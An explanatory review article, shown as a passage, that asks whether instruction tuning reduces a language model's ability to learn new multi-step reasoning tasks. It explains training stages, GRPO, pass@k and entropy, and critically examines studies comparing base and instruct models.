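# Does instruction tuning make a language model less adaptable to new multi-step reasoning tasks?

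## What are base and instruction-tuned models, and what counts as adaptability?

A large language model predicts text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage. It produces an answer by repeatedly sampling a token and adding it to the passage. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They often publish these open-weight models in two versions. The base model has been trained only to predict text. The instruct model is the base model after further training to follow requests, which is called instruction tuning.

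Someone who wants to train a model for a new task, such as solving logic puzzles or operating a company's booking software, could start from either the base model or the instruct model. The instruct model already follows instructions, which makes it seem the safer choice, but some researchers suspect that instruction tuning leaves a model less able to learn anything new.

### How a base model becomes an instruct model

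Pre-training comes first and takes most of the work. Developers feed the model text from the web, books and code, and adjust its weights so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. Modern models often train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on post-training. The Olmo 3 models are a good example because the Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of their development. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

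Continual pre-training, or mid-training, keeps the same objective and changes the data. For Olmo 3 this meant another 100 billion tokens, picked to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the model can handle. The result is the base model. (The mid-training mix already contains some instruction data, so "base" is a looser word than it sounds.)

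Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) follows. Its data are prompts paired with example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, SFT minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer's $t$-th token after seeing the prompt and the tokens before it. The arithmetic is the same as in pre-training, except that every target is now part of a response somebody wants imitated. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to one prompt, a better and a worse. In its commonest open form, direct preference optimization (DPO), it raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Last comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own answers and earns a reward when a check finds them correct. The check might be a known solution to a maths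 problem, or a set of tests that a program must pass.

These later stages are short. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, the family's reasoning variant, took about 56 days to train, with about 47 spent on the base model and nine on SFT, DPO and RL combined. A popular view, which Lambert quotes from the 2023 paper *LIMA*, is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pre-training, and that later training mostly selects a format for talking to users. If that were entirely true, a base model and its instruct version should learn a new task about equally well once each had the format right.

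RL can also start from the base model, with no SFT first. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with DeepSeek-V3 Base in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, and the model's accuracy on a 2024 American competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Further training can start from any checkpoint, meaning the weights saved at one point in training, that the developer has released.

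The RL method in that experiment was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model samples a group of $G$ answers, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

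Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, with limits on how far one update can go. The group mean replaces the second network, of similar size, that an older method, PPO, needs. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If eight of the 16 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each. Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that dividing by the standard deviation produces large advantages on questions that nearly all answers get right or nearly all get wrong. If none is correct, every reward equals the mean and the question provides no signal from correctness. GRPO therefore can't use correctness to improve a starting model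 that never produces a right answer.

### One question, two kinds of output

Lambert prompts two models with the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with Jeb Bush as governor of Florida and John McCain as a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute trained from that base, names Bush in a complete sentence, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

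Slides from a University of Washington course compare the outputs of a pre-trained and a post-trained model. Given the prompt "Q: What is 2+2? A:", the pre-trained model produces "Four. But when you differentiate it, it becomes 0." and then continues with a passage in Chinese about how fast one must travel to catch up with light. Given the question without the "Q:" and "A:" labels, the post-trained model returns "2 + 2 equals 4."

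The base model's weights contain the fact in both cases, but its output doesn't take the form of an answer because many web documents continue this way. An automatic grader that looks for the answer at the end of the output would mark "Four" wrong, so the base model's score would understate what its weights contain.

### Pass@k and entropy

Sampling many answers to each problem reduces the effect of a single unlucky output. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems that its model, Codex, solves in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Averaged over the three, pass@1 is about 36%. With 100 attempts, Codex is almost certain to solve the first two problems, and its chance on the hardest rises to $1 - 0.995^{100}$,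 or about 39%, so pass@100 is about 80%. On the paper's full set of 164 problems, the model solved 28.8% with one sample and 70.2% with 100.

Nobody knows the true probabilities in practice. Chen and colleagues therefore draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute for each problem

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that $k$ of those samples, picked at random, include a correct one. With 10 samples, two of them correct, pass@5 comes to $1 - 56/252$, or 0.78. (The tempting shortcut $1-(1-c/n)^k$ gives 0.67, and is biased.)

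The choice of $k$ in pass@k can reverse a ranking. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions of them trained by RL. The RL-trained models led at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine points at $k=128$. Pass@1 is average accuracy, which is what a user experiences. Pass@k at large $k$ comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all, though in mathematics a faulty argument sometimes produces the right number by luck, and this becomes more likely with more attempts.

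In agentic tasks, a model works over many turns, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and reacting to what they return. Someone who relies on an agent wants it to succeed every time, so a high pass@k is not enough. Lambert's *Lecture 11*, from the same course, distinguishes pass@k, which requires at least one of $k$ attempts to succeed, from pass^k, which requires all $k$ to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.9, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 66%.

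Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token. If $p_j$ is the probability of the $j$-th token in the vocabulary, then, in the form that *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) uses,

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

With four candidate tokens and natural logarithms, the entropy $H$ is 1.39 when each token has probability 0.25. It falls to 0.17 when one token has probability 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, and to zero when one token has probability 1.

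Averages over real answers tend to be low on this scale, since most tokens in a sentence are easy to predict. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and measured 0.184 after a moderate amount of SFT and 0.024 after far too much. The two checkpoints scored almost the same on a standard set of maths problems, 15.2% and 15.8%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. That difference could matter a good deal for RL, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of sampled answers, and near-identical answers tend to get equal rewards.

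### What "adapts better" can mean

Researchers comparing how well base and instruction-tuned models handle a new task measure quite different things. A common measure is the model's score when the task is described in the prompt and the model gets no further training. Strictly speaking, the model hasn't adapted, and its score reflects how much its earlier training covers the task and its format. Base models can score very badly on this measure for reasons that have little to do with ability. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, found that the base version of LLaMA-2 13B scored close to random guessing under these conditions.

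A second quantity is how much a model improves when its prompt includes examples, which is called in-context learning. The experimenter puts a few solved problems before the new one and does not change the model's weights. Bigoulaeva and colleagues compared base models given such examples with instruction-tuned models given none. They warned against using the scores to judge which kind of model is better, because instruction tuning exposes a model to far more task data than fits in a prompt, often from closely related tasks. They looked instead at whether the two kinds of model succeed and fail on the same tasks.

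Improvement from weight updates is what most people mean by training a model for a task, and the suspicion about instruction tuning concerns it most directly. The new training can be SFT on example solutions or RL on the model's own attempts. For agentic tasks the SFT examples are trajectories, full records of an attempt with its reasoning, tool calls and results. (Trainers leave the tool results out of the loss, so that the model learns to make the calls and not to predict what comes back.)

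$S(n)$ is a model's score after training on $n$ examples of the new task, up to a budget of $N$. The final score is $S(N)$, and the gain is $S(N) - S(0)$. Data efficiency is the smallest $n$ at which $S(n)$ reaches some fixed score. Reinforcement learning has older terms for much of this. The surveys *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) list "jumpstart" for the initial benefit, "asymptotic performance" for the level a learner finally settles at, and "time to threshold" for the training it needs to reach a set level.

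These measures can disagree. Here is an invented pair of models, with scores in percent:

| New training examples | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 16 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 42 |

The base model gains 30 points and the instruct model 12, but the base model still ends two points lower. The instruct model needs at most 100 examples to reach 35%, while the base model needs between 1,000 and 10,000. The same runs therefore make the base model look more adaptable if we compare gains, and less adaptable if we compare final scores. If the test had only 100 problems, each score would have a standard error of about five points, so the final two-point gap would be well within the noise. The table also doesn't show what happens at 100,000 examples, where the base model might overtake the instruct model because it is improving faster.

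Gain is the hardest of the three to interpret. A model that starts with a low score has more room to improve, and its early improvement may come from learning where to put the answer. Lambert reports a case from NVIDIA in which the same model was trained with the same GRPO method on the same software-repair tasks, but in two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model's tool calls to the tools and returns the results. The score rose from 3.8 to 26.4 in an unfamiliar harness, and from 34.6 to 35.2 in one the model already handled well. The larger gain, 22.6 points compared with 0.6, therefore went with the lower final score.

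Measures of adaptability also differ in whether they count the effort spent on earlier training. The *Curriculum Learning* survey calls a measure "weak transfer" if it leaves that effort out and "strong transfer" if it includes it. Weak transfer suits someone who downloads a model that is already instruction-tuned, but not a developer deciding whether to do the tuning.

### The question, and who has to answer it

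To measure adaptability, researchers can train a base model and the instruct model that its developers made from it on the same examples of a new multi-step task, or give both the same RL problems and the same amount of computation. A multi-step task is one whose answer depends on a chain of intermediate results or actions. The researchers then test both models on problems that neither has seen. The instruct model is less adaptable if it ends with a lower score or needs more data to reach the same score. This result would not by itself show that instruction tuning reduced the capacity of the weights to improve, which researchers call plasticity, because the base model could do better for more mundane reasons.

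Guides to fine-tuning open-weight models disagree about which kind of model to start from. Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup*, part of the documentation for a fine-tuning service, recommends base models only for research and for teams that run the whole post-training pipeline themselves. For a specific task or domain, it recommends fine-tuning a post-trained model. Unsloth's *What Model Should I Use for Fine-tuning?* bases the choice on the amount of data. It recommends an instruct model for fewer than 300 examples, either kind for 300 to 1,000, and generally a base model for more than that. For a team with 5,000 examples of one narrow task, the first guide therefore recommends a post-trained model, while the second generally recommends a base model.

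Research teams also differ in which model they start RL from. Guo and colleagues skipped SFT because they hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model explores. Yue and colleagues observe that open projects in coding and visual reasoning usually start RL from instruction-tuned models, mainly because RL directly from a base model was unstable and achieved little in those areas.

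Trying both the base and the instruction-tuned model is possible but expensive. For one 9-billion-parameter agent, Lambert estimates that a standard RL run takes eight multi-GPU machines two to three days, plus about $3,150 for the sandboxed environments in which the agent acts. Sometimes the base model isn't available at all. Qwen's developers, for example, never released the base version of Qwen 3 32B, one of the strongest open models of its size in 2025.

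## Do base models reason better before any further training?

The simplest way to compare a base model with its instruct version is to give both the same problems without training either further. Many published comparisons leave out the base model. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models scored up to 33 points higher on a set of school maths problems, contrary to what most people expect. Most of that gap probably comes from how the researchers prompted, sampled and graded the two kinds of model, so it is not strong evidence that instruction tuning damages reasoning.

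### School maths, with and without examples

Munjal and colleagues tested 16 models with public weights: eight base models and their eight instruct versions, from 0.6 billion to one trillion parameters. They scored them by pass@20, so a problem counts as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. Their easiest benchmark, GSM8K, has 1,319 school word problems. In the zero-shot condition a model sees only the problem and a request to reason step by step. In the few-shot condition, eight worked solutions come before the problem. The scores, in percent, were:

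| Model | Base, zero-shot | Instruct, zero-shot | Base, eight examples | Instruct, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
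| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without worked examples, the base model scores higher than its instruction-tuned version in seven of the eight pairs. It leads by 32.7 points for Llama3-70B and by 31.2 for the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2. With eight examples, each version scores higher in four pairs, and no base model leads by more than four points. Munjal and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning changes how reasoning is elicited and makes a model more dependent on worked examples.

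The zero-shot instruct scores are odd, though. The smallest instruct model in the table scores 84.8%, while the largest, Kimi-K2 instruct, scores 67.6%. Kimi-K2 instruct also scores 94.2% on Math-500, a set of 500 much harder problems, so it has not lost the ability to do school arithmetic. Something in the zero-shot setup seems to have lowered the larger instruct models' scores by about 30 points, and adding eight examples removed the problem.

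The answer format is one possible explanation. The instruct models had to return everything, including their reasoning, as a JSON object, a strict data format with named fields. The base models wrote freely, and a second small model then extracted the first final answer from their text. The researchers show hand-checked answers for Math-500 but none for GSM8K, so this explanation is a guess.

### Twenty attempts that were not alike

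The researchers also generated the 20 attempts differently for the two kinds of model. For base models, they used chain-of-thought decoding, which starts each answer with a different one of the 20 most probable first tokens, then always picks the most probable next token.

The instruct models sampled every token at a temperature of 0.05. A temperature of $T$ replaces each token's probability $p_j$ with $p_j^{1/T}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature of 0.05 raises every probability to the 20th power before rescaling. If two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the less likely one then comes up about once in 3,300 draws. Twenty attempts at this setting can therefore be nearly identical, and a formatting failure in one would probably recur in the rest.

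Pass@20 puts an instruct model that keeps repeating one answer at a large disadvantage, because the model scores only if that answer is right. Suppose a base model gets a certain problem right on only one attempt in five. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is $1 - 0.8^{20}$, or 98.8%. The base model could therefore score far higher even though most of its attempts are wrong.

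Munjal and colleagues tested how well base models do with stronger sampling. They make no causal claim about instruction tuning, and they leave testing instruct models with the same sampling to future work. Their base scores show that models have much of the skill needed for GSM8K before instruction tuning, but not that a base model reasons better than its instruct version.

### Harder maths and a change of grader

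The base advantage mostly disappears on Math-500, although the same sampling mismatch applied. With the standard grader, the instruct model leads in six of the eight pairs. The exceptions are Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, whose base versions lead by 12.4 and 10.8 points.

Those two leads depend on the grader. When the researchers regraded the answers with Math-Verify, the 14B gap fell to 0.8 points and the 8B gap to zero. The 14B instruct model's score rose from 78.0% to 84.4%, while its base version's fell from 88.8% to 85.2%. Both graders check answers written in LaTeX, the typesetting code for mathematics, and both make mistakes. Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model had used a command that displays fractions in a larger size. Both graders rejected "C" where the answer key had the letter in brackets.

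Under Math-Verify, the instruct model leads in five pairs and ties in one. The base model leads in the other two, by four problems and two problems out of 500. The instruct model's lead is largest among small models. For Llama3-3B, the instruct model scores 64.2% and the base model scores 33.6%.

Munjal and colleagues also ran four of the instruct models on Math-Perturb Hard, a set of 279 problems altered so that a memorised solution template no longer works. Kimi-K2 fell from 94.2% on Math-500 to 76.3%, and Llama3-70B from 59.8% to 22.2%. They interpret these drops as a sign that the skill of instruction-tuned models is brittle, but they give no base model scores for this test, so the base models might have dropped just as far. The size of the drop also depends on the grader. Qwen3-14B loses 38 points under one and 16 under the other.

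### Medical calculations

MedCalc has about 1,000 clinical calculations of 55 types, such as working out a risk score from a patient's notes. Munjal and colleagues use it to test whether the gains from instruction tuning carry over to a less familiar domain. The base model scores higher zero-shot in six of the eight pairs. The instruct model scores higher in the other two, by 4.8 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.1.

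The two largest base leads, 33.1 points for Llama3-3B and 22.6 for SmolLM-3B, are probably due to an error in the table. The paper splits MedCalc into seven categories, and the two models' base scores match to two decimal places in six of them, which is unlikely to happen by chance with models from different developers. Llama3-3B's base score is also ten points above that of Llama3-70B, which would be surprising even without the matching scores. The base scores for Qwen3-0.6B with one worked example also look copied, because they are identical to those for Qwen3-8B with none.

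In the other pairs, the base model's lead is harder to dismiss, and an example in the prompt doesn't remove it. With one worked example, Kimi-K2's base version rises from 76.2% to 89.4% and its instruct version from 70.1% to 74.8%. For Llama3-70B, the base version gains ten points and the instruct version loses two. This is the opposite of what happened on GSM8K.

The pattern across categories suggests that lucky guesses account for part of the base models' lead. With one example, the base versions of all seven pairs with believable figures lead in risk, severity and diagnosis. Clinical scores of these kinds are often small whole numbers, so 20 varied guesses have a good chance of including the right one. For Kimi-K2, the base lead is 35 points in diagnosis, 34 in severity and 28 in risk. It is under nine points for laboratory values and under two for physical measurements, which are harder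 to guess. The paper doesn't report scores for a single attempt, which would help separate skill from luck.

### Comparisons that don't depend on sampled answers

A researcher can avoid the sampling problem by reading a model's answer directly from its probabilities. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, did this with questions about the US population. In one version of their test, they give the model a question with lettered options, such as whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana. If the model gives probability 0.01 to the letter for "yes" and 0.03 to the letter for "no", they count its answer as a 25% chance of "yes" and compare that with survey data. A score of 0 means the model does no better than a simple guess that ignores the person's characteristics, and 100 means its answers are statistically indistinguishable from the survey.

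One study compared base and instruct versions of five models on 94 tasks, each about how a yes-or-no outcome, such as diabetes or home ownership, varies with two to five characteristics. Overall, the instruct model did as well as or better than the base model in all five families. Instruction tuning raised the score on a number of tasks from zero to above zero. It lowered scores less often, though it did so on some tasks for DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 3 27B. Scores were low, with the best open models averaging 17 or 33 out of 100, depending on how the question was asked.

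These tasks test stored knowledge of statistics, so they can't settle questions about multi-step reasoning. They do show that base models don't do better in every comparison. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a smaller, similarly mixed result for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an". The instruct models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" in a task that involves arithmetic, although the base models could work out the number. The paper attributes the difference to training data, since instruction tuning concentrates on mathematics.

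### Mixing the two sets of weights

Few-shot tests come a little closer to measuring adaptability, because the model has to use information in the prompt. In a small example from *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2026), a Llama 3 70B base model answered 12 when prompted with "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". It had picked up from the two examples that it should add an extra 1 to each sum.

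İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, asked how this ability changes between a base model and its instruct version. Developers rarely release the checkpoints in between, so the researchers made substitutes by mixing the two sets of weights, a technique called partial adaptation:

$$W_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,W_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,W_{\text{instruct}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the base model, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the instruct model. If a weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.28 in the instruct model, it becomes 0.25 at $\lambda = 5/8$. No training is involved. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/8 on 18 pairs of models and 21 datasets, with 1 to 20 examples in the prompt.

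The base model beat the instruct model in nine of the 18 pairs and lost in the other nine. The best score always came at some $\lambda$ below 1. In 17 pairs a mixture beat both original models, and in the remaining pair, Mixtral 8x22B, the pure base model was best. The best $\lambda$ was 4/8 or 5/8 in 11 pairs. The gains were small, at most 2.5 points over the better of the two original models.

Instruction following usually suffered. To measure it, İrsoy and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with those of a version of GPT-4. The mixtures with the best few-shot scores won less often than the full instruct models, by between 0.9 and 16.6 percentage points. Four successive 70-billion-parameter Llama releases show how much this cost varies:

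| Model | Base | Instruct | Best mixture | Best $\lambda$ | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.6 |
| Llama-3 70B | 68.5 | 66.6 | 70.4 | 3/8 | −6.0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 69.0 | 69.8 | 71.3 | 4/8 | −5.3 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 |

Instruction tuning lowered few-shot scores in the older releases and raised them slightly in the newer ones. The pattern in $\lambda$ is less regular for the smaller Llama models, but the base model still leads in the Llama-2 and Llama-3 pairs and trails in the later ones. A 2023 result about the effects of instruction tuning may therefore not hold for a recent model.

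For larger models, a less drastic mixture kept most of both abilities. Llama-2 70B at $\lambda = 5/8$ scored 5.9% higher (relative) than the instruct model on the few-shot tests and lost at most 1% of its win rate.

The peak below 1 may mean that instruction tuning overshoots and destroys something useful, with forgetting as one possible cause, but it isn't proof. A mixture also beat the base model in 17 pairs, so moving part of the way towards the instruct model helped. The researchers chose the best of nine values on the same datasets they report, which slightly inflates the mixtures' scores. The benchmark is also a weak test of long reasoning, because most of its datasets are classic language tasks, such as classifying sentiment or finding a name in a passage, and the prompts ask for an answer straight away, with no written steps. A chatty model does badly on such tests even if it knows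 the answer.

### Examples that contradict a model's habits

Examples in a prompt can draw out a skill the model already has, or they can give it information it could not have had, such as how a particular person tends to answer questions. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested these two uses separately in *Spectrum Tuning* and got different results. They call the ability to use such new information in-context steerability.

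One study compared base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. It tested three prompt formats on each model and kept the best, to avoid penalising the instruct models for an unfamiliar prompt. In 24 comparisons across eight ordinary capability datasets, instruction tuning raised accuracy significantly in eight and lowered it in two. On tasks where the examples have to override the model's expectations, it lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven.

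Instruction tuning can lower accuracy only slightly while making a model's probabilities much worse. One task is to predict a person's answers in the World Values Survey from up to 21 of that person's other answers. Gemma's base version got 42.1% right and its instruct version 40.4%. But average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, was 1.50 for the base version and 4.10 for the instruct version. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 22% and 1.7%. The instruct version often gave nearly all the probability to a wrong answer, and providing 21 of the person's other answers didn't reduce this overconfidence.

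Sorensen and colleagues speculate about the cause but don't test their explanations. For example, instruction tuning may create expectations too strong for a few examples to shift, and it may train models too heavily on questions with one right answer. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) adds that the loss of steerability grows as training pressure increases, which makes the effect less likely to be specific to the three released models.

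This is the best evidence so far that instruction tuning makes a model less adaptable in any sense. But it concerns opinions, preferences and random draws, not multi-step problems with a checkable answer. A new reasoning task could resemble either kind. Learning an unusual notation for a familiar type of puzzle mostly draws on a skill the model already has, while a puzzle whose rules contradict the usual ones requires the model to override its usual approach.

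### Do instruct models solve different tasks?

Another drawback of using released instruct models for research is that outsiders seldom know how the models were trained. Bigoulaeva and colleagues avoided this problem by doing the instruction tuning themselves. They trained 90 models from three base models, Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B. For each standard instruct model, they used 20,000 examples from a mixture of 37 language tasks.

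Across tasks, the tuned models' scores without examples had a statistically significant positive rank correlation with the base models' scores with examples. The tuned models didn't solve any of the harder reasoning tasks that the base models failed when given examples. Those tasks came from outside the training mixture, and on all six the 13B base model scored a little higher than its tuned version. On a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, the base model scored 58.2% and the tuned version 51.0%, where guessing would give 25%. On three others, including one that requires tracking seven shuffled objects, both models scored close to chance.

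Where tuning helped, it helped most on tasks like those in the training data. On SNLI, which was in the training mixture and tests whether one sentence follows from another, the tuned 13B model scored 80.7%, while the base model with examples scored 37.0%, barely above chance. When the researchers removed all tasks of this type from the mixture, accuracy on MNLI, a similar test, was 51%. Adding back one related task raised it to 56%, and adding MNLI itself raised it to 65%. On a test of social reasoning, the tuned and base models both scored above 60% with English prompts, and both fell to about 34%, again close to chance, when the researchers translated the prompts into Scottish Gaelic.

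Formatting caused trouble here too. With no examples, the Llama-2 13B base model scored 0.7% on GSM8K, far worse than guessing. The tuned Mistral model scored 1.9%. It reportedly tended to add unnecessary text and print every option with a tick emoji beside its choice, which made its answers hard to grade.

The correlation fits the view that instruction tuning mostly draws out abilities learned in pre-training. But the tuning was only a single pass over 20,000 examples, with no preference training or RL, and current instruct models go through much more.

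Bonial and colleagues, who share an author with that study, propose that examples help a base model locate the relevant part of what it learned in pre-training, while an instruct model can do this from the instruction alone. If so, an instruct model that gains little from examples hasn't lost any ability, because it didn't need their help. That would explain why instruction tuning did no general harm in Sorensen and colleagues' capability tests. It doesn't explain their steerability results, where only the examples contained the necessary information and the instruct models used it less well than the base models did.

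## Which model learns more from worked examples of a new task?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on worked examples instead of putting them in its prompt. In a few studies that fine-tuned a base model and its instruct version on the same examples of tasks that take a single response, the instruct model generally scored as well or better. But since 2025, several papers have argued that the base model learns better, because training an instruct model directly often lowers its scores. Most of those drops look like damage to skills the instruct model already had. That damage matters, but a model can forget old skills and still learn new ones quickly.

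### The quick-learner result of 2023

Evidence from before this debate favoured instruction tuning. In *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners*, Gupta, Sawant and colleagues (2023) compared T5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model from Google, with Tk-Instruct, which is T5-3B after instruction tuning on 757 language tasks. They fine-tuned both models on 119 further tasks from the same collection. They scored the outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures, from 0 to 100, how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the output in the same order.

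| Examples per task | T5-3B, separate models | Tk-Instruct, separate models | T5-3B, one model for all tasks | Tk-Instruct, one model for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | – | 65.9 | – | 66.8 |
| 200 | – | 68.3 | – | 70.4 |
| 1,000 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 68.1 | 73.1 |
| All | 71.0 | 72.0 | – | 74.7 |

The paper's best-known claim is that Tk-Instruct needs only about 6% of the data to nearly match T5. It scores 70.4 with 200 examples per task, while T5 scores 71.0 with all the data. But this comparison changes both the model and the training setup, because the Tk-Instruct model trained on all 119 tasks together and each T5 model trained on one. When both use a separate model for each task, Tk-Instruct scores 68.3 with 6% of the data and passes T5's best score only with 1,000 examples per task, about 25% of the data.

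The lead also shrinks as the data grows. With separate models, it falls from 2.8 points at 1,000 examples to 1.0 point with all of them, as one would expect if instruction tuning gave a head start that more examples gradually make up for.

Part of Tk-Instruct's lead may come from the prompts. Its training examples included a description of the task and two solved cases, while T5's contained only inputs and outputs. Gupta and colleagues checked whether practice on other tasks could explain the result. They trained T5 on the same 757 tasks without instructions, then on 200 examples of each new task. It scored 64.3 against Tk-Instruct's 68.3, but the two models' prompts still differed.

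The benefit varied by task. When each task had its own model, Tk-Instruct's best score was higher at working out what a pronoun refers to (82.8 to 74.4) but lower at judging whether a question has an answer (75.2 to 80.4). The paper also reports a 23-point loss for Tk-Instruct at writing titles when one model learns all the tasks, but that figure probably comes from mislabelled columns. As labelled, the results show T5's title score rising from 47 to 67 and its score on miscellaneous tasks falling from 76 to 42 when a shared model replaces the separate ones. Swapping the two labels would make both changes small.

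The 6% is not a reliable estimate for current models. T5 dates from about 2020, and developers now often mix instruction data into the training of the base model itself, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, so a modern base model may already have much of what Tk-Instruct gained from instruction tuning. Modern instruct models have also had preference training and RL, which Tk-Instruct had not. Most of the 119 tasks call for a label or a sentence, with no long chain of reasoning.

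### Four ways to start

A more recent comparison comes from a team that had to make the choice. *Intern-S1* (2025), a technical report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes how the laboratory built a large scientific model on top of Qwen3 and wanted to know whether to begin with base or instruct weights. The team tried four routes with a small model:

- SFT directly on the instruct model
- continual pre-training of the instruct model, then SFT
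- SFT directly on the base model
- continual pre-training of the base model, then SFT

The instruct model had an advantage only on the coding benchmark. Elsewhere the starting point made little difference, with or without the extra pre-training.

The team's explanation is that post-training can either bring out an ability the base model already has or add a skill it lacks. In the first case, later SFT will bring out the ability just as well from the base weights. In the second, a developer who goes back to the base model loses the added skill. On this account, the small model's original post-training had taught it to code better, but had mostly activated existing ability in other subjects.

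This is a guess, as the team says, and they did not measure which skills the original post-training had added. It is still useful because it makes a prediction. In neither case does the base model finish ahead, so a clear win for a base model under equal training would need some other explanation. The team concluded that an instruct model is an acceptable starting point. (They also compared entropy, which matters more for RL.)

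Results are similar for very small models. In *CLASS-IT*, Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025) trained models with 100 million and 140 million parameters on about 91 million words, roughly as many as a ten-year-old has encountered. They instruction-tuned copies of each on telephone conversations, on questions and answers about Simple Wikipedia articles, or on both. They then fine-tuned every version on standard language-understanding tasks, with up to 10,000 examples per task.

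On every task, at least one instruction-tuned version beat the version without instruction tuning. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because there were several instruction-tuned versions and only one alternative, so the best of them would often win by luck. The differences were small, and no single recipe won on every task. The instruction-tuned versions had also processed about 180 million more words, counting repeats, so even a consistent gain might have come from the additional training. We can't learn much about multi-step reasoning from models this small, but these results give no sign that instruction tuning blocks later learning.

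### The same programming examples for both models

The clearest recent comparison on a reasoning task uses competitive programming. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base and the post-trained Qwen3-8B on the same 80,000 examples. In one condition a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the solutions. In another, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-8B wrote them together. These are the scores on OJBench, a set of contest problems, with the base model's worked out from the gaps that the paper reports:

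| Who wrote the solutions | Qwen3-8B-Base after SFT | Qwen3-8B after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-8B together | 7.8 | 25.4 |

Qwen3-8B scored 18.8 before any of this training. Training on the stronger model's solutions cut that score by more than half, to about the base model's final score. The base model improved with the same data, so it would seem the better learner if only gains were compared.

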